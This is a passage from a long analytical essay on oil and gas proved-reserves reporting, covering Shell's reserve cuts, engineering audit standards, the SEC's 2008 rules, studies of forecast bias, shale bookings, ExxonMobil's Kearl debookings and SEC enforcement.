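In April 2004 Brinded, the new head of exploration and production, said he was confident that Shell's reserves now met the SEC's requirements. But in February 2005, after engineers had reviewed substantially all of its reserves one reservoir at a time, Shell removed another 1.37 billion boe from its proved reserves for the end of 2003. *Royal Dutch/Shell cuts reserves again* (Dittrick, 2005) cited a consultancy's estimate that the five cuts together equalled 30% of the reserves Shell originally reported for 2002. Engineers found nearly a quarter of that total only through the reservoir-by-reservoir review, which is a reason to distrust any quick review of a large portfolio,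 including one that covers 90% of it.

### Whether the barrels came back

In April 2004, Brinded forecast that Shell would rebook 85% of the withdrawn barrels within a decade. The withdrawn total was then 4.35 billion boe, so Shell would have to rebook about 3.7 billion by 2014 for the forecast to be correct.

Demirmen wrote in 2006 that Shell had already rebooked some of the reserves at Kashagan and Ormen Lange. Beyond such fields, the forecast is hard to check, because Shell publishes its proved reserves by region, and those figures do not distinguish rebooked barrels from new ones. In 2008 the SEC also changed its definition of proved reserves to accept some kinds of technical evidence it had previously refused, so a field could qualify again without any new information about it.

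The forecast looks optimistic because of Nigeria, where Shell's reviewers had found about 1.55 billion boe that did not qualify. Even if Shell had rebooked every barrel it had withdrawn elsewhere, it would still have needed about 0.9 billion boe from Nigeria to reach 85%. From 2006 militants attacked its operations in the Niger Delta and shut down much of its production there, and in 2010 Shell began to sell some of its onshore licences.

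Shell was right that Gorgon's gas would eventually reach a market. In September 2009 Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell made the final investment decision on the project, at an expected cost of 43 billion Australian dollars. The decision met the test Shell had adopted in 2003 and came well within Brinded's decade, but it also came 12 years after Shell first told investors the gas was proved. The plant shipped its first cargo in 2016, 19 years after Shell first made that claim. At the 10% discount rate of the standardized measure, a dollar that arrives 19 years late is worth about 16 cents.

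## The engineers who make and audit the estimates

In 2008 the SEC rewrote its definition of proved reserves and required companies to tell investors about the people who estimate their reserves. In the new definition, reasonable certainty means a high degree of confidence, but an engineer still has to judge how much confidence the data justify.

At most companies, a reservoir engineer on the team that runs a field makes the first estimate of its reserves. A central reserves group then checks it against the SEC's rules and combines it with the estimates for other fields, and senior managers approve the total. The largest companies, such as ExxonMobil, mostly rely on their own staff. Smaller producers often hire a consultancy such as Ryder Scott or Gaffney Cline, partly because banks that lend against oil fields want a figure from someone other than the borrower. Hart Energy's *What Lies Beneath*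 reported that the Canadian company EnCana had outsiders audit all of its reserves every year, while many other large producers had only a portion audited.

### What the financial auditor checks

The accounting firm that audits a company's financial statements does not give an opinion on its reserves. Companies report the quantities "along with but independent of" those statements, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Reserves reporting debate stirs movement for reform* put it, and label the tables "unaudited". The accountants ask management how it made the estimate and whether the estimator was qualified, and they look for conflicts with what they already know, but they don't examine the geology themselves.

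Reserves still affect the audited accounts through depletion, which spreads the cost of a field over its barrels. An auditor who signs off on the profit must therefore be satisfied with the reserves estimate used to calculate depletion, and usually relies on an engineer's work to check it. Purvis (2017), a petroleum engineer, warned other engineers in a set of slides to expect "much deeper review" of their methods and assumptions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, later tightened its rules on relying on a company's own specialists, starting with accounts for years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

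This check is weakest for proved undeveloped reserves, because they have little effect on depletion and the accountants have little reason to examine them. Most of the barrels that Shell removed from its proved reserves were undeveloped.

A witness told the House Financial Services Committee in July 2004 that academic research had found investors did not consider unaudited reserves disclosures reliable enough to value a company unless other audited disclosures supported them.

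### The engineers' auditing standards

The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) wrote standards for estimating and auditing reserves before the SEC had defined proved reserves. Ron Harrell of Ryder Scott recalls in *SPE Estimating and Auditing Standards* that the first version, published in 1977, defined terms, recommended minimum qualifications and required independence, objectivity and confidentiality. SPE revised the document in June 2001 to match the industry's 1997 reserves definitions, and described it in *Estimating and Auditing Standards for Reserves* (2001) as voluntary. It revised the standards again in March 2007, when it issued the Petroleum Resources Management System (PRMS), and in June 2019, to match the 2018 PRMS, according to JPT's *Reserves Committee Wraps Active Year*.

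The standards require more experience of auditors than of estimators. An estimator needs at least three years' practical experience in petroleum engineering or production geology, including one year of estimating reserves. An auditor needs ten years, including at least five in charge of such estimates. Both also need a relevant degree or a professional licence. These requirements are modest and don't cover the accuracy of past estimates, so an engineer who had consistently overestimated reserves could still qualify as an auditor.

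Under the standards, an outside engineer with a significant financial interest in the client is not independent. Consultants also routinely declare in their reports that their fee does not depend on the result. The effect of a consultancy's ownership on its independence is harder to judge. The oilfield services company Baker Hughes bought Gaffney Cline in 2008, so the consultancy's parent sells equipment and services to companies whose reserves the consultancy may review. An investor would want to know this, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

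Under the standards, auditors on a company's own staff should instead be objective. They should belong to a group that answers to top management or the board, stay out of operating and investment decisions, and be free to report irregularities upwards. Shell's reserves auditor would not have met these standards, because he reported to the managers he audited.

Engineers offer three services that sound alike:

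| Service | Who sets the published figure | What the outside engineer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an estimate | The outside engineer | How much oil and gas qualifies |
| Reserves audit | The company | Whether the company's methods, data and quantities are reasonable |
| Process review | The company | Whether the company's procedures and controls are adequate |

An engineer who prepares an estimate works from the raw data, field by field. An auditor starts from the company's finished estimate and reviews enough of the evidence to give an opinion on the methods, the data, the thoroughness of the work, the classification of the reserves and the reasonableness of the quantities. Many auditors make their own estimates for the larger fields and compare totals. In a process review, the engineer looks only at how the company arrives at its figures, so a company with a sound procedure could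 pass even if its figures were wrong.

SPE admits that nobody can define "reasonable" precisely, but a company's estimate does not meet its standard if it differs from the auditor's by more than 10%. Auditors usually apply this limit to the company's total, but they can apply it to a single field, depending on what the client hired them to do.

Ryder Scott filed a typical audit letter for Alta Mesa Holdings, an Oklahoma producer, for the end of 2018. The audit covered 96% each of the company's proved liquids and proved gas, and Ryder Scott found the estimates reasonable in the aggregate, within the 10% tolerance. The audit did not review the company's economic analysis. Readers could easily miss this limit, which matters because oil counts as proved only if it is economic to produce.

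### An audit that passes

Suppose a company has five fields and produces 20 million barrels a year. An auditor makes an independent estimate of the proved reserves in each field.

| Field | Company (million barrels) | Auditor (million barrels) | Company against auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | +67% |
| B | 40 | 44 | −9% |
| C | 30 | 38 | −21% |
| D | 60 | 55 | +9% |
| E | 20 | 18 | +11% |
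| Total | 200 | 185 | +8% |

The company passes, although three of its five fields are outside the tolerance and the largest disagreement is 67%. An auditor who applied the tolerance to each field would have rejected the estimates for A, C and E.

There is a good case for judging the total rather than each field. Estimates for single fields are noisy, and two careful engineers could easily differ by 20% on a young field such as C, so a field-by-field limit would mostly penalize ordinary disagreement. These errors partly cancel out in the total, and investors own shares in the whole company.

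This reasoning fails if the gap at field A isn't due to noise. Perhaps 20 million of its barrels are gas that nobody has agreed to buy. Those barrels don't qualify under the SEC's rule, and an underestimate at field C can't make them qualify, just as Shell's uncounted fuel gas could not have justified its bookings at Gorgon. A good auditor would object to the classification whatever the total was. But an investor who reads only that the total is reasonable can't tell that the auditor and the company disagreed about A.

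The tolerance is also wide compared with changes in the reserves replacement ratio, the number investors watch most closely. Suppose the company's total matched the auditor's last year and is 8% too high this year. The extra 15 million barrels add 75 percentage points to the company's ratio, yet the auditor passes both years' estimates because each is within the tolerance. An audit of this kind therefore can't confirm that a company replaced 100% of its production. It can catch an overstatement as large as Shell's, which was about 30% of the corrected figure, if the auditor applies the SEC's definition and not the company's.

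### The 2008 disclosure rules

Item 1202 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, part of Subpart 1200, the oil and gas disclosure rules that the SEC added in 2008, requires a company to describe the internal controls it uses when estimating reserves and the qualifications of the technical person mainly responsible for overseeing the estimate. The company doesn't have to hire an outside engineer, but if it tells investors that an outsider audited the reserves, it also has to give the qualifications of the person who oversaw the audit.

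A company that says an outsider prepared, audited or reviewed its estimates must file the outsider's report. For an estimate or an audit, the report has to cover, among other things:

- who commissioned it and for what purpose
- the share of the company's reserves that it covers, and where they are
- the data, methods and main economic assumptions
- the uncertainties in the estimate and the possible effects of regulation
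- the engineer's conclusions and signature

Before this, a company could mention a respected consultancy without saying that the consultancy had looked at only a few fields. The share covered is probably the most useful item on the list, since readers could not otherwise tell an audit of 30% of the reserves from one of 96%.

However, the filing duty applies only when the company claims that an outsider was involved. A company that hires a consultancy, dislikes its findings and never mentions it in a filing does not have to file the consultancy's report. Investors therefore see only some of the reviews, and these are probably more favourable than the rest.

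### Whether to require an outside engineer

In December 2007 the SEC asked whether it should require independent assessments of the estimates in companies' filings, and it later decided not to. John Lee, a petroleum engineering professor who was an academic fellow on the SEC's staff when it wrote the new rules, explained the decision to reporters. According to Business Recorder, he said the SEC had concluded that a company's own engineers knew its acreage better than outsiders, and that there probably would not be enough auditors to do the work.

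Company engineers' knowledge of their reservoirs is a good argument against making outsiders prepare every estimate. Someone who has worked on a reservoir for ten years knows which pressure gauge was faulty and which well the crew completed badly, and an outsider may not. That knowledge is a much weaker argument against audits, because an auditor leaves the estimate with the company's engineers and asks them to defend it. Companies also have to hire accountants to audit their finances, even though accountants don't understand a business as well as its managers do.

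The shortage was a more serious obstacle, at least in the short term. Large companies have to file their annual reports within 60 days of the end of the year, so every client would want the same engineers in the same weeks. Reviews also cost money, and a small producer has fewer barrels over which to spread the cost. But the SEC could have phased in a requirement, or asked for an audit of each major field every few years.

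Critics of the decision wanted at least a move in that direction. Bala Dharan, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Business Recorder that the next step was to look at whether more companies could adopt outside review. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, objects that companies that hire outsiders decide how much to involve them and what information they see. The complaint is fair, because consultants commonly accept a client's data on ownership, costs and production without verifying it independently.

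From 31 December 2003, Canada's securities regulators required oil companies to rely on independent evaluators. Oil & Gas Journal's *Assessing the need for a better reserves reporting system* welcomed the rule but warned that no system could be foolproof. The regulators have since exempted some of the largest producers. Even so, the rule shows that a country with a large oil industry could find enough engineers to do the evaluations, although Calgary already had many consultancies and the American market is much bigger.

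Even if reserves audits were compulsory, companies would still pay for them. A company chooses its auditor and can replace a strict one, and losing a big client costs a consultancy years of fees. Purvis listed "moral hazard" in reserves audits as a growing concern and suggested that financial auditors might one day hire the engineers. That would put the financial auditor between the company and the engineer judging its reserves, but the company would still pay the financial auditor.

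### How accurate the estimates are

In 1976 the engineer E. C. Capen published *The Difficulty of Assessing Uncertainty*, a paper on how well people in the oil industry understood the limits of their knowledge. He asked technical audiences factual questions and had them answer with ranges that were supposed to have a stated chance, such as 90%, of containing the truth. More than half of the true answers fell outside the ranges. People told to be almost certain gave ranges about as narrow as people told to be much less sure.

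According to AAPG Wiki, the reference site of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, the test showed that people set ranges that deserve much less confidence than they think. The test used general knowledge, but engineers don't seem to do better in their own field. A 2015 SPE briefing cites later studies that blamed chronic bias for the industry's poor results in the last decades of the twentieth century.

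The best evidence from real fields comes from Norway, where a company that commits to developing a field must give the government low, mean and high production forecasts for each year. In *Production Forecasting* (2020), Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained these confidential forecasts for 56 oil fields approved between 1995 and 2017. For 32 of the fields, they could compare the forecast range with actual production over the first four years.

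| Outcome over the first four years | Well-judged forecasts | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low forecast | 10% | 59% |
| Inside the range from low to high | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high forecast | 10% | 10% |
| Below the mean forecast | About 50% | 84% |

The low forecast corresponds to a P90, which production should reach nine times out of ten, but production reached it only about four times out of ten. In roughly 30% of fields, production was less than half the mean forecast. These figures make the companies' forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because the researchers moved each forecast to the year when the field actually started, and 69% of projects started late.

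Bratvold and colleagues probably made the ranges look worse than they were by adding up the variances of single years to get a range for four years together. This is correct only if good and bad years are independent, though a poor reservoir tends to underperform every year. If four equally uncertain years rose and fell together, the true range would be twice as wide as the calculated one. But this error should grow as more years are added, and the share of fields below the low forecast hardly changed when they used anywhere from two to seven years. The 84% figure doesn't depend on the ranges, so the forecasts were optimistic in any case.

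They then asked whether the forecasters were mistaken or dishonest. Forecasts were more optimistic after the oil price had been low, when projects needed better numbers to win approval, and the researchers took this as a sign of possible deception. The oil price explained about 5% of the variation when they compared the same years and 57% when they allowed a three-year lag, after smoothing the data. This is thin evidence, because a long lag and smoothing can make two unrelated series look connected. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, a later study of 71 Norwegian forecasts, tested field size, reservoir complexity and the oil price as predictors and found that they did not explain the bias.

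Companies elsewhere have also produced less than they forecast. *Production Forecasting Optimism* cites Nandurdikar and Wallace's 2011 study of nearly 150 major projects, which found that the industry delivered 75% of the production it had forecast, and 55% where there were underground problems.

These forecasts are made for investment decisions, and most concern how fast a field will produce oil rather than how much it will yield. Norwegian fields as a group had nearly caught up with their forecasts after 20 years, though many needed wells and spending that were not in the original plan. Estimates of quantity did worse, as Carstens (2021) reported in *BAD NEWS*, citing a consultant's finding that reserves estimates for some 40 Norwegian fields were on average almost 20% higher at approval than after production had started.

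Outsiders can check estimates of proved reserves against the revisions that companies publish each year. Lee, Gomez and McVay (2020), in *Technical Revisions Reveal Overconfidence in US and Canadian Reserves Estimates*, studied 32 companies that filed in the United States and 34 in Canada from 2007 to 2017. (Lee is the professor who had worked on the SEC's rules.) They looked at technical revisions, which come from new information about the rock and the wells rather than from prices. They reasoned that if proved reserves are a true P90, about 90% of these revisions should be upward. The share was 72% in Canada and 51% in the United States.

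The 90% benchmark looks too demanding for a single year, because a year's data don't show how much oil a field will finally yield. If a field's recoverable oil has a standard deviation of 25 million barrels and a year of production reduces this by a tenth, the P90 rises by 3.2 million barrels on average, because the engineer is less uncertain. But the best estimate also moves up or down, typically by about 11 million barrels, so the chance of an upward revision is only 62% even if the engineer has done everything right.

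Adding fields together raises the figure again. If the P90s of ten independent fields of this kind are simply added up, the total has an 82% chance of rising. Canada's 72% is within that range and may be quite good. The American 51% is below it, and is about what one would expect if companies were booking their most likely estimate.

Ryder Scott's *Recent studies measure bias in production forecasts* drew attention to another result from the same study, that American proved reserves were within 1% of actual reserves. Proved reserves are meant to be conservative, so figures that are right on average are too high, though the same accuracy would be good in a best estimate.

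Canada's outside evaluators may not be the reason for its better score, because the two systems differ in other ways. Canadian companies report probable reserves separately, so they can keep less certain barrels out of the proved figure. Lee and colleagues think that American companies, which don't have to separate the categories, publish a single figure that falls between a proved estimate and a best estimate. The American sample also includes only companies that listed price revisions separately, which the researchers acknowledged could bias the result.

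A fairer test would compare similar American companies with and without outside engineers. The 2008 disclosure rules make that possible because they require companies that rely on an outside engineer's report to file it. But companies don't hire outside engineers at random. Many do so because a bank insists, and banks are most likely to insist when the borrower is small or its fields are risky.

### Where professional judgment helps

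A definition can keep untested rock out of the proved area, but an engineer still has to choose the decline curve for a well with two years of data. It helps if the engineer has done this for hundreds of other wells and would be embarrassed to get it badly wrong. Professional standards also give an engineer grounds to refuse. Ryder Scott's chief executive, Dean Rietz, said the firm looks for proved reserves that rise year after year, because the SEC disapproves of decreases. That practice came from experience with the SEC and is stricter than the 10% tolerance.

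Engineers have also exposed bad figures when auditors did not. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an engineer brought the reserves scandal at the American gas company El Paso to light through the Houston Business Journal. In 2016 Lea Frye, an engineer at Anadarko Petroleum, complained to the SEC that the company had misled investors about a field it valued at $4 billion and later wrote off. A professional code can encourage people to report bad figures, but it doesn't protect their jobs, as Shell's reserves auditor recognized when he explained why he had not been more forceful.

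The standards help least with a bias that the whole profession shares. If most engineers set their ranges too narrow, an auditor will find a colleague's narrow range reasonable. More sophisticated methods have not fixed this. The number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600% between 1995 and 2017, but Bratvold and colleagues found that the Norwegian forecasts improved until about 2008, then deteriorated, and were as poor at the end of the period as at the beginning.

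Over roughly the same 22 years, weather forecasters improved their seven-day forecasts until they were as good as the five-day ones had been. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, while a reservoir engineer may wait a decade and by then has often moved to another field or company. Bratvold and colleagues suggest starting from the record of similar past projects and rewarding people for unbiased forecasts rather than for getting projects approved. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (2022) used 71 Norwegian fields to test three ways of correcting for past bias.

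All of these remedies depend on someone tracking how accurate past estimates were, which is easier in Canada than in the United States. In *Two Years of Experience with the New Canadian Oil and Gas Disclosure Legislation*, David Elliott of the Alberta Securities Commission called Canada's technical revisions a "pure" measure of the quality of estimates. *A Review of Technical Revisions in Annual Information Form Filings* (2005) pointed out that the corresponding line in American filings also includes development drilling and economic changes. An investor who wants to judge an American company's engineers has to subtract the price effects first, which is possible only if the company has chosen to list them.

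## 2010 to 2026: the revised rules in use

Companies first applied the SEC's 2008 definition to their reserves at the end of 2009. They now use the average of the prices on the first day of each month, and they can count bitumen, the tar-like oil in Canada's oil sands. They can also book undrilled locations further from a productive well if they are reasonably certain that the rock there will produce, whereas the old rule required certainty. They normally need a plan to drill those locations within five years. The rules for undrilled locations probably changed American figures most, because they took effect just as companies began to drill shale on a large scale.

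### Shale and the five-year limit

Shale is rock so tight that a company has to fracture it with high-pressure fluid before much oil or gas will flow. One layer can run under several counties, so a few good wells are decent evidence that the land between them will produce too.

In the earlier example of a field with 100 drilling units, the old rule normally let the company book eight undrilled units, or 1.6 million barrels, after one successful well. If the company can show under the new rule that the rock is continuous across the whole field, its drilling plan sets the limit. If it plans ten wells a year, it can book 50 units, or 10 million barrels. If it halves its budget, it has to remove 5 million barrels, even though the evidence about the rock has not changed.

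Proved reserves of shale gas rose from about 34 trillion cubic feet at the end of 2008 to 97 trillion two years later, according to government figures. Most of this growth probably came from drilling rather than the new rules, because production grew almost as fast. Annual production rose from about 2.1 to 5.3 trillion cubic feet over the same period, a factor of 2.5, compared with 2.8 for reserves.

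Shale now dominates the national total. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, surveys producers every year, and EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026) put shale at 60% of the country's proved oil and 65% of its proved gas. Much of the shale total consists of gas that no well is producing yet. That was true of 36% of proved shale gas, against 23% of other gas outside Alaska. (These "nonproducing" reserves include some finished wells that are not flowing, so they slightly overstate what is undrilled.)

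A company that drills all its proved undeveloped reserves within five years should convert about a fifth of them to developed reserves each year. ExxonMobil converted 0.7 billion of 6.2 billion boe in 2017, according to its *Form 10-K* (2018), and 0.8 billion of 7.3 billion in 2018. At that rate, about 11% a year, converting the whole stock would take nine years.

The rule allows longer periods in special circumstances, and ExxonMobil relied on this for very large projects and for places where pipelines or plants were full. Its list of reserves that had remained undeveloped for five years or more included Gorgon and Kashagan, two of the fields that Shell had booked too early. ExxonMobil's bookings are much easier to defend because both fields were producing by then, and the undeveloped gas at Gorgon depended on compressors that the field would not need until later.

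Shale companies have less excuse for delay because a well takes weeks, not years, but they do change their minds about where to drill. In Pennsylvania in 2024, downward revisions and other changes removed 26.9 trillion cubic feet of gas, about a quarter of the state's opening reserves, while extensions and discoveries added 23.8 trillion. Lower gas prices explain some of the removals. The rest appear to come from companies dropping some undrilled locations from their plans while booking others, so the total changes less than the list of wells included in it.

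### The price falls of 2015 and 2020

The table shows how revisions changed American proved oil reserves, in billions of barrels, using EIA figures.

| Year | Revisions and other changes | Purchases minus sales | Both together | Total at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 39.9 |
| 2015 | −4.5 | 0.0 | −4.5 | 35.2 |
| 2016 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| 2017 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 42.0 |
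| 2018 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 47.1 |
| 2019 | −3.0 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 47.2 |
| 2020 | −8.4 | 0.3 | −8.0 | 38.2 |
| 2021 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 44.4 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 48.3 |
| 2023 | −3.9 | 1.7 | −2.2 | 46.4 |
| 2024 | −3.8 | 3.0 | −0.8 | 46.0 |

The first column can mislead because EIA calculates it as whatever makes the year's figures balance. Purchases and sales within one country should roughly cancel, but reported purchases exceeded sales by 12 billion barrels over the eleven years, perhaps because many sellers were small companies outside the survey. Any such error also shows up as a downward revision, so the two columns together are a better guide.

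Under the SEC's averaging method, the benchmark American oil price was about $95 a barrel in 2014 and $50 in 2015. Companies lost 4.5 billion barrels, or 11% of their opening reserves. By the end of 2018 they had more than made up the loss, although the price was still only about $66. Costs had fallen, and newer wells produced more.

In 2020 the average price fell from about $56 to $40. This was a smaller drop than in 2015, but it removed 17% of reserves, partly because $40 was close to the cost of producing much of the oil. Another reason is that undrilled shale had become a larger part of the total, and companies were cutting their drilling budgets. JPT reported that ExxonMobil removed 2 billion boe in the United States that year, partly because it planned to spend less on shale. Most of the loss was again temporary, with companies recovering about 7 billion of the 8 billion barrels by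 the end of 2022.

Price explains less of the most recent decline. EIA attributed the decline to low prices in *Alaska proved reserves increased in 2024, while nationwide proved reserves fell* (2026). This is plausible for gas, whose price fell 13% in 2024, but the oil price fell only 1%.

The number of proved barrels lost when the price falls depends on the kind of field. For an existing well, a lower price only makes it unprofitable sooner. The well in the first section started at 1,000 barrels a day and closed at 50. If the price halves and the company closes it at 100 instead, the well loses about 5% of its remaining oil. An undrilled location can lose all its proved barrels at once, because the company may decide not to drill it. A mine can also lose all of them at once if each barrel costs about the same to dig up.

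### Kearl

ExxonMobil and its Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil, run an open-pit oil sands mine at Kearl in Alberta. At the end of 2016, ExxonMobil removed all 3.5 billion barrels at Kearl from its proved reserves because the year's average price was too low. ExxonMobil (2017) said that this would not affect the mine's operation or its outlook for production. That proved correct, and the company's combined bitumen output from Kearl and its other Canadian operations was 304,000 barrels a day in 2016, 305,000 in 2017 and 310,000 in 2018.

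Fortune (2017) reported that the company had just become 14% smaller. Its reserves fell by more, about 19%, because the 14% figure excludes the 1.5 billion boe it produced during the year.

ExxonMobil restored about 900 million boe of reserves in North America at the end of 2017, according to World Oil's *ExxonMobil adds 2.7 Bbbl to reserves, replaces 183% of 2017 production*. Kearl's reserves were restored a year later. BOE Report described their second removal in 2020, when the oil price fell again.

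| Year-end | All proved reserves (billion boe) | Proved bitumen (billion barrels) | Changes due mainly to price (billion boe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20.0 | n/a | −3.5 at Kearl, −0.8 elsewhere in North America |
| 2017 | 21.2 | 1.0 | +0.9 in North America |
| 2018 | 24.3 | 4.2 | +3.6, including 3.4 at Kearl |
| 2019 | 22.4 | 3.9 | n/a |
| 2020 | 15.2 | 0.1 | −3.1 at Kearl, −0.6 at Cold Lake |

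(Cold Lake is another of the company's oil sands projects. Lower spending also contributed to the 2020 cuts.)

Kearl's barrels qualified as proved reserves, stopped qualifying and then qualified again, all within the rules, whereas most of the barrels Shell withdrew had never qualified. An oil company's proved reserves are the amount it could profitably recover if last year's prices lasted forever. For a mine with high costs, a fall of a few dollars a barrel can therefore remove all of its proved reserves.

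The reserves replacement ratio is almost meaningless in years when price changes remove or restore large volumes of reserves. Including the reserves removed because of low prices, ExxonMobil's ratio for 2016 was about −220%, far worse than Shell's corrected −5% for 1999. The company publicised a figure of 65%, which counted only the additions. For 2018 the ratio was over 300%, but again about 65% without the barrels that higher prices restored. The lower figure is the better guide to the company's exploration results, and readers can calculate it only because ExxonMobil stated how much of the change was due to price. Oil & Gas 360 carried the company's claim that it had replaced 108% of its production over ten years. Two years earlier, when Kearl was excluded from its reserves, its ten-year figure was 82%.

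The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group often critical of oil companies, objected to how little ExxonMobil and Imperial disclosed about Kearl's return to reserves. IEEFA (2019) found no hint of it in their earnings releases for the third and fourth quarters of 2018, and only one short sentence in the annual report. Shell had also explained its 1998 increase in a single sentence, although ExxonMobil's sentence at least gave the number of barrels and the reason.

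ExxonMobil's published averages also make Kearl's return hard to follow. The company received $29.70 a barrel for bitumen in 2017 and spent $21.39 producing it. In 2018 it received $28.66 and spent $22.93, so its margin fell from $8.31 to $5.73 in the year Kearl qualified again. This may be because the averages cover all the company's bitumen over the whole year, while the SEC's test uses prices on twelve particular days and the future costs of one mine. But an outsider could not reproduce the result from these figures.

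Shareholders had complained about the 2016 removal too, alleging in *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp* that the company had not adequately disclosed how likely Kearl was to lose its proved status. The SEC had also been investigating how ExxonMobil valued its assets, and ended that investigation in 2018 without taking action.

The 2008 rules offer a partial remedy by letting a company also publish estimates of its reserves at other prices. Estimates of Kearl's reserves at prices $10 higher and $10 lower would have shown investors in advance how precarious the booking was. The SEC made these estimates optional, and companies with barrels near the threshold have the least reason to publish them.

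### What shale wells produced

In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal checked the output forecasts that 29 shale companies had given investors between 2014 and 2017 against production data for about 16,000 wells in Texas and North Dakota. Roughly two-thirds of the forecasts looked too high. Together, the wells were on course to produce nearly 10% less oil and gas than forecast, and in some areas the gap was over 50%.

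An overall shortfall of 10% is modest by the standards of the major projects described in the previous section. It is also uncertain, and could be too high or too low, because the newspaper, like the companies, had to project 30 years of output from a few years of data. A well that follows the hyperbolic curve from the first section, with b at 1 and a starting decline rate of 2 a year, produces less than half of its 30-year total in the first three years, so any estimate made then is mostly a guess about later output.

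More important for the SEC's rules, these forecasts were not proved reserves. They were estimates of a typical well's output that companies gave in presentations, often based on their best acreage. A company can tell investors at a conference to expect a million barrels a well and book 700,000 in its annual report. The reporting therefore doesn't show that proved reserves were overstated, though it does suggest that the people who produced both numbers tended to be optimistic. They probably also underestimated how much closely spaced wells reduce each other's output, an error that would affect the proved figures too.

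### Comment letters and enforcement

The SEC polices disclosure mostly by letter. Its staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they write to the company when something looks wrong. The company replies, sometimes promising to change its next report, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. Companies must also disclose staff comments that have gone unresolved for a long time. ExxonMobil listed none in its reports for 2017 and 2018.

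In letters about reserves, SEC staff have concentrated on undeveloped reserves. They ask how much a company converted during the year and what it spent, why some locations have waited more than five years, and whether it combined several causes in one line of revisions. In October 2009 the staff also published their view that adopting a development plan requires a final investment decision, not just an intention to develop. That requirement would have ruled out Shell's 1997 booking at Gorgon.

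This kind of review takes little work, and it can catch a company whose numbers conflict. If a company books 500 undrilled wells and drills 40 a year, anyone can see that it will need more than 12 years to drill them all. The staff cannot easily check whether a well will produce 700,000 barrels or 500,000, because they have few petroleum engineers and get the raw data only if they ask for it.

Formal cases have been rare, and the best known since 2010 concern valuations and promotional claims more than proved volumes. Miller Energy Resources, a small Tennessee company, bought oil and gas properties in Alaska in late 2009 for less than $5 million and reported them as worth $480 million. In August 2015 the SEC accused it of accounting fraud, alleging that the chief financial officer had taken values from a reserves report that did not measure what a buyer would pay, and had counted $110 million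 of equipment twice. The SEC also alleged that costs in a second report were knowingly understated.

Miller filed for bankruptcy that October and agreed to a $5 million penalty the following January, and two former executives agreed to pay $125,000 each. In 2017 Miller's auditor, KPMG, which had also been one of Shell's auditors, paid more than $6.2 million to settle charges over its audits of Miller. The case shows the harm that can follow when someone treats the discounted value of reserves as a market price, and that financial auditors don't always catch the error.

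Houston American Energy made its claims outside the formal reserves tables. In 2009 and 2010 it told investors that an area in Colombia where it had a stake held between one and four billion barrels. The SEC charged the company and its chief executive with fraud in 2014, and they settled the following year without admitting the charges.

The claim about ExxonMobil is harder to assess. In January 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that an employee had complained to the SEC about the company's valuation of its fields in the Permian Basin, a large shale region in Texas and New Mexico. According to the complaint, managers pressed staff in 2019 to assume that drilling would speed up more than the staff thought realistic, which raised the fields' estimated value. ExxonMobil called the claims false and said its drilling had beaten its plans.

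The complaint concerned an internal valuation, not the proved reserves that ExxonMobil filed. Drilling speed matters for both, though, because of the five-year limit. Twenty rigs that each drill 15 wells a year can reach 1,500 locations in five years, and at 20 wells a year they can reach 2,000. An optimistic assumption about speed therefore lets a company book a third more wells.

The SEC has not announced any charges over the complaint, which may mean it found nothing or could not prove anything. Separately, in October 2022 the Department of Labor ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two scientists it had fired after suspecting them of leaking to the newspaper, and to pay them more than $800,000. ExxonMobil disputed the finding. An engineer at a large company today might still reasonably worry as much about speaking up as Shell's reserves auditor did.

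### Probable and possible reserves

Since 2010 companies have been able to report probable and possible reserves in their filings, but only a small minority do. ExxonMobil's reserves tables for 2017 and 2018 contain only proved reserves.

Legal risk is probably the main reason few companies file a total for proved, probable and possible reserves. A company will usually recover less than that total, so filing it invites a lawsuit, and the company gains little because investors have few competitors' totals to compare it with. A company can also give investors a large number outside its SEC filings. ExxonMobil's announcement of its 2016 reserves put its "resource base" at more than 91 billion boe, over four times its proved reserves, and noted that the term does not correspond to the SEC's probable or possible categories. The SEC's definitions do not govern that figure, so investors cannot compare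 it with another company's.

This leaves the United States roughly where it was before 2008, with companies reporting a strict figure in their filings and a looser one in press releases. Canada requires every company to disclose probable reserves, so none has to go first. I expect an American requirement would be more useful than the option to disclose them has been, although it would also give the SEC's few engineers more figures to check.

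### Larger, and somewhat easier to compare

American proved oil reserves rose from about 21 billion barrels at the end of 2008 to 46 billion at the end of 2024. Annual production rose faster, from about 1.8 to 4.8 billion barrels, so the reserves now cover fewer years of output. If the new rules had mainly let companies claim more oil on paper, reserves should have grown faster than production. The rules let companies book barrels earlier than the old ones would have, but companies have been drilling wells to produce many of them.

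Comparisons between companies have improved in one respect, because all companies now use an averaged price, which one unusual day can't distort much. The average does not always leave more barrels in reported reserves than the old single-day price would have. The oil price ended 2015 well below the year's average, so the old rule would have removed more barrels. It ended 2016 and 2020 above the average, so the old rule might have removed fewer.

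The five-year limit makes companies' reserves harder to compare, because two companies with identical acreage can now report different reserves if one plans to drill faster. The new figure may still be an improvement for investors, since it reflects a company's spending plans, but part of it now depends on intentions that managers can change quickly.

There is little sign that the estimates became more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that American companies did worse than Canadian ones, and most of the years they studied fell under the new rules. In the national oil figures above, revisions and net purchases together were positive in five years out of eleven, negative in five and almost zero in one. Price changes account for a lot of that, so it is weak evidence by itself, but neither result looks like the run of upward revisions that cautious estimates should produce. The 2008 rules changed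 what counts as reserves and who must be named, but they did not require companies to publish how their past estimates had turned out in a form anyone could score.

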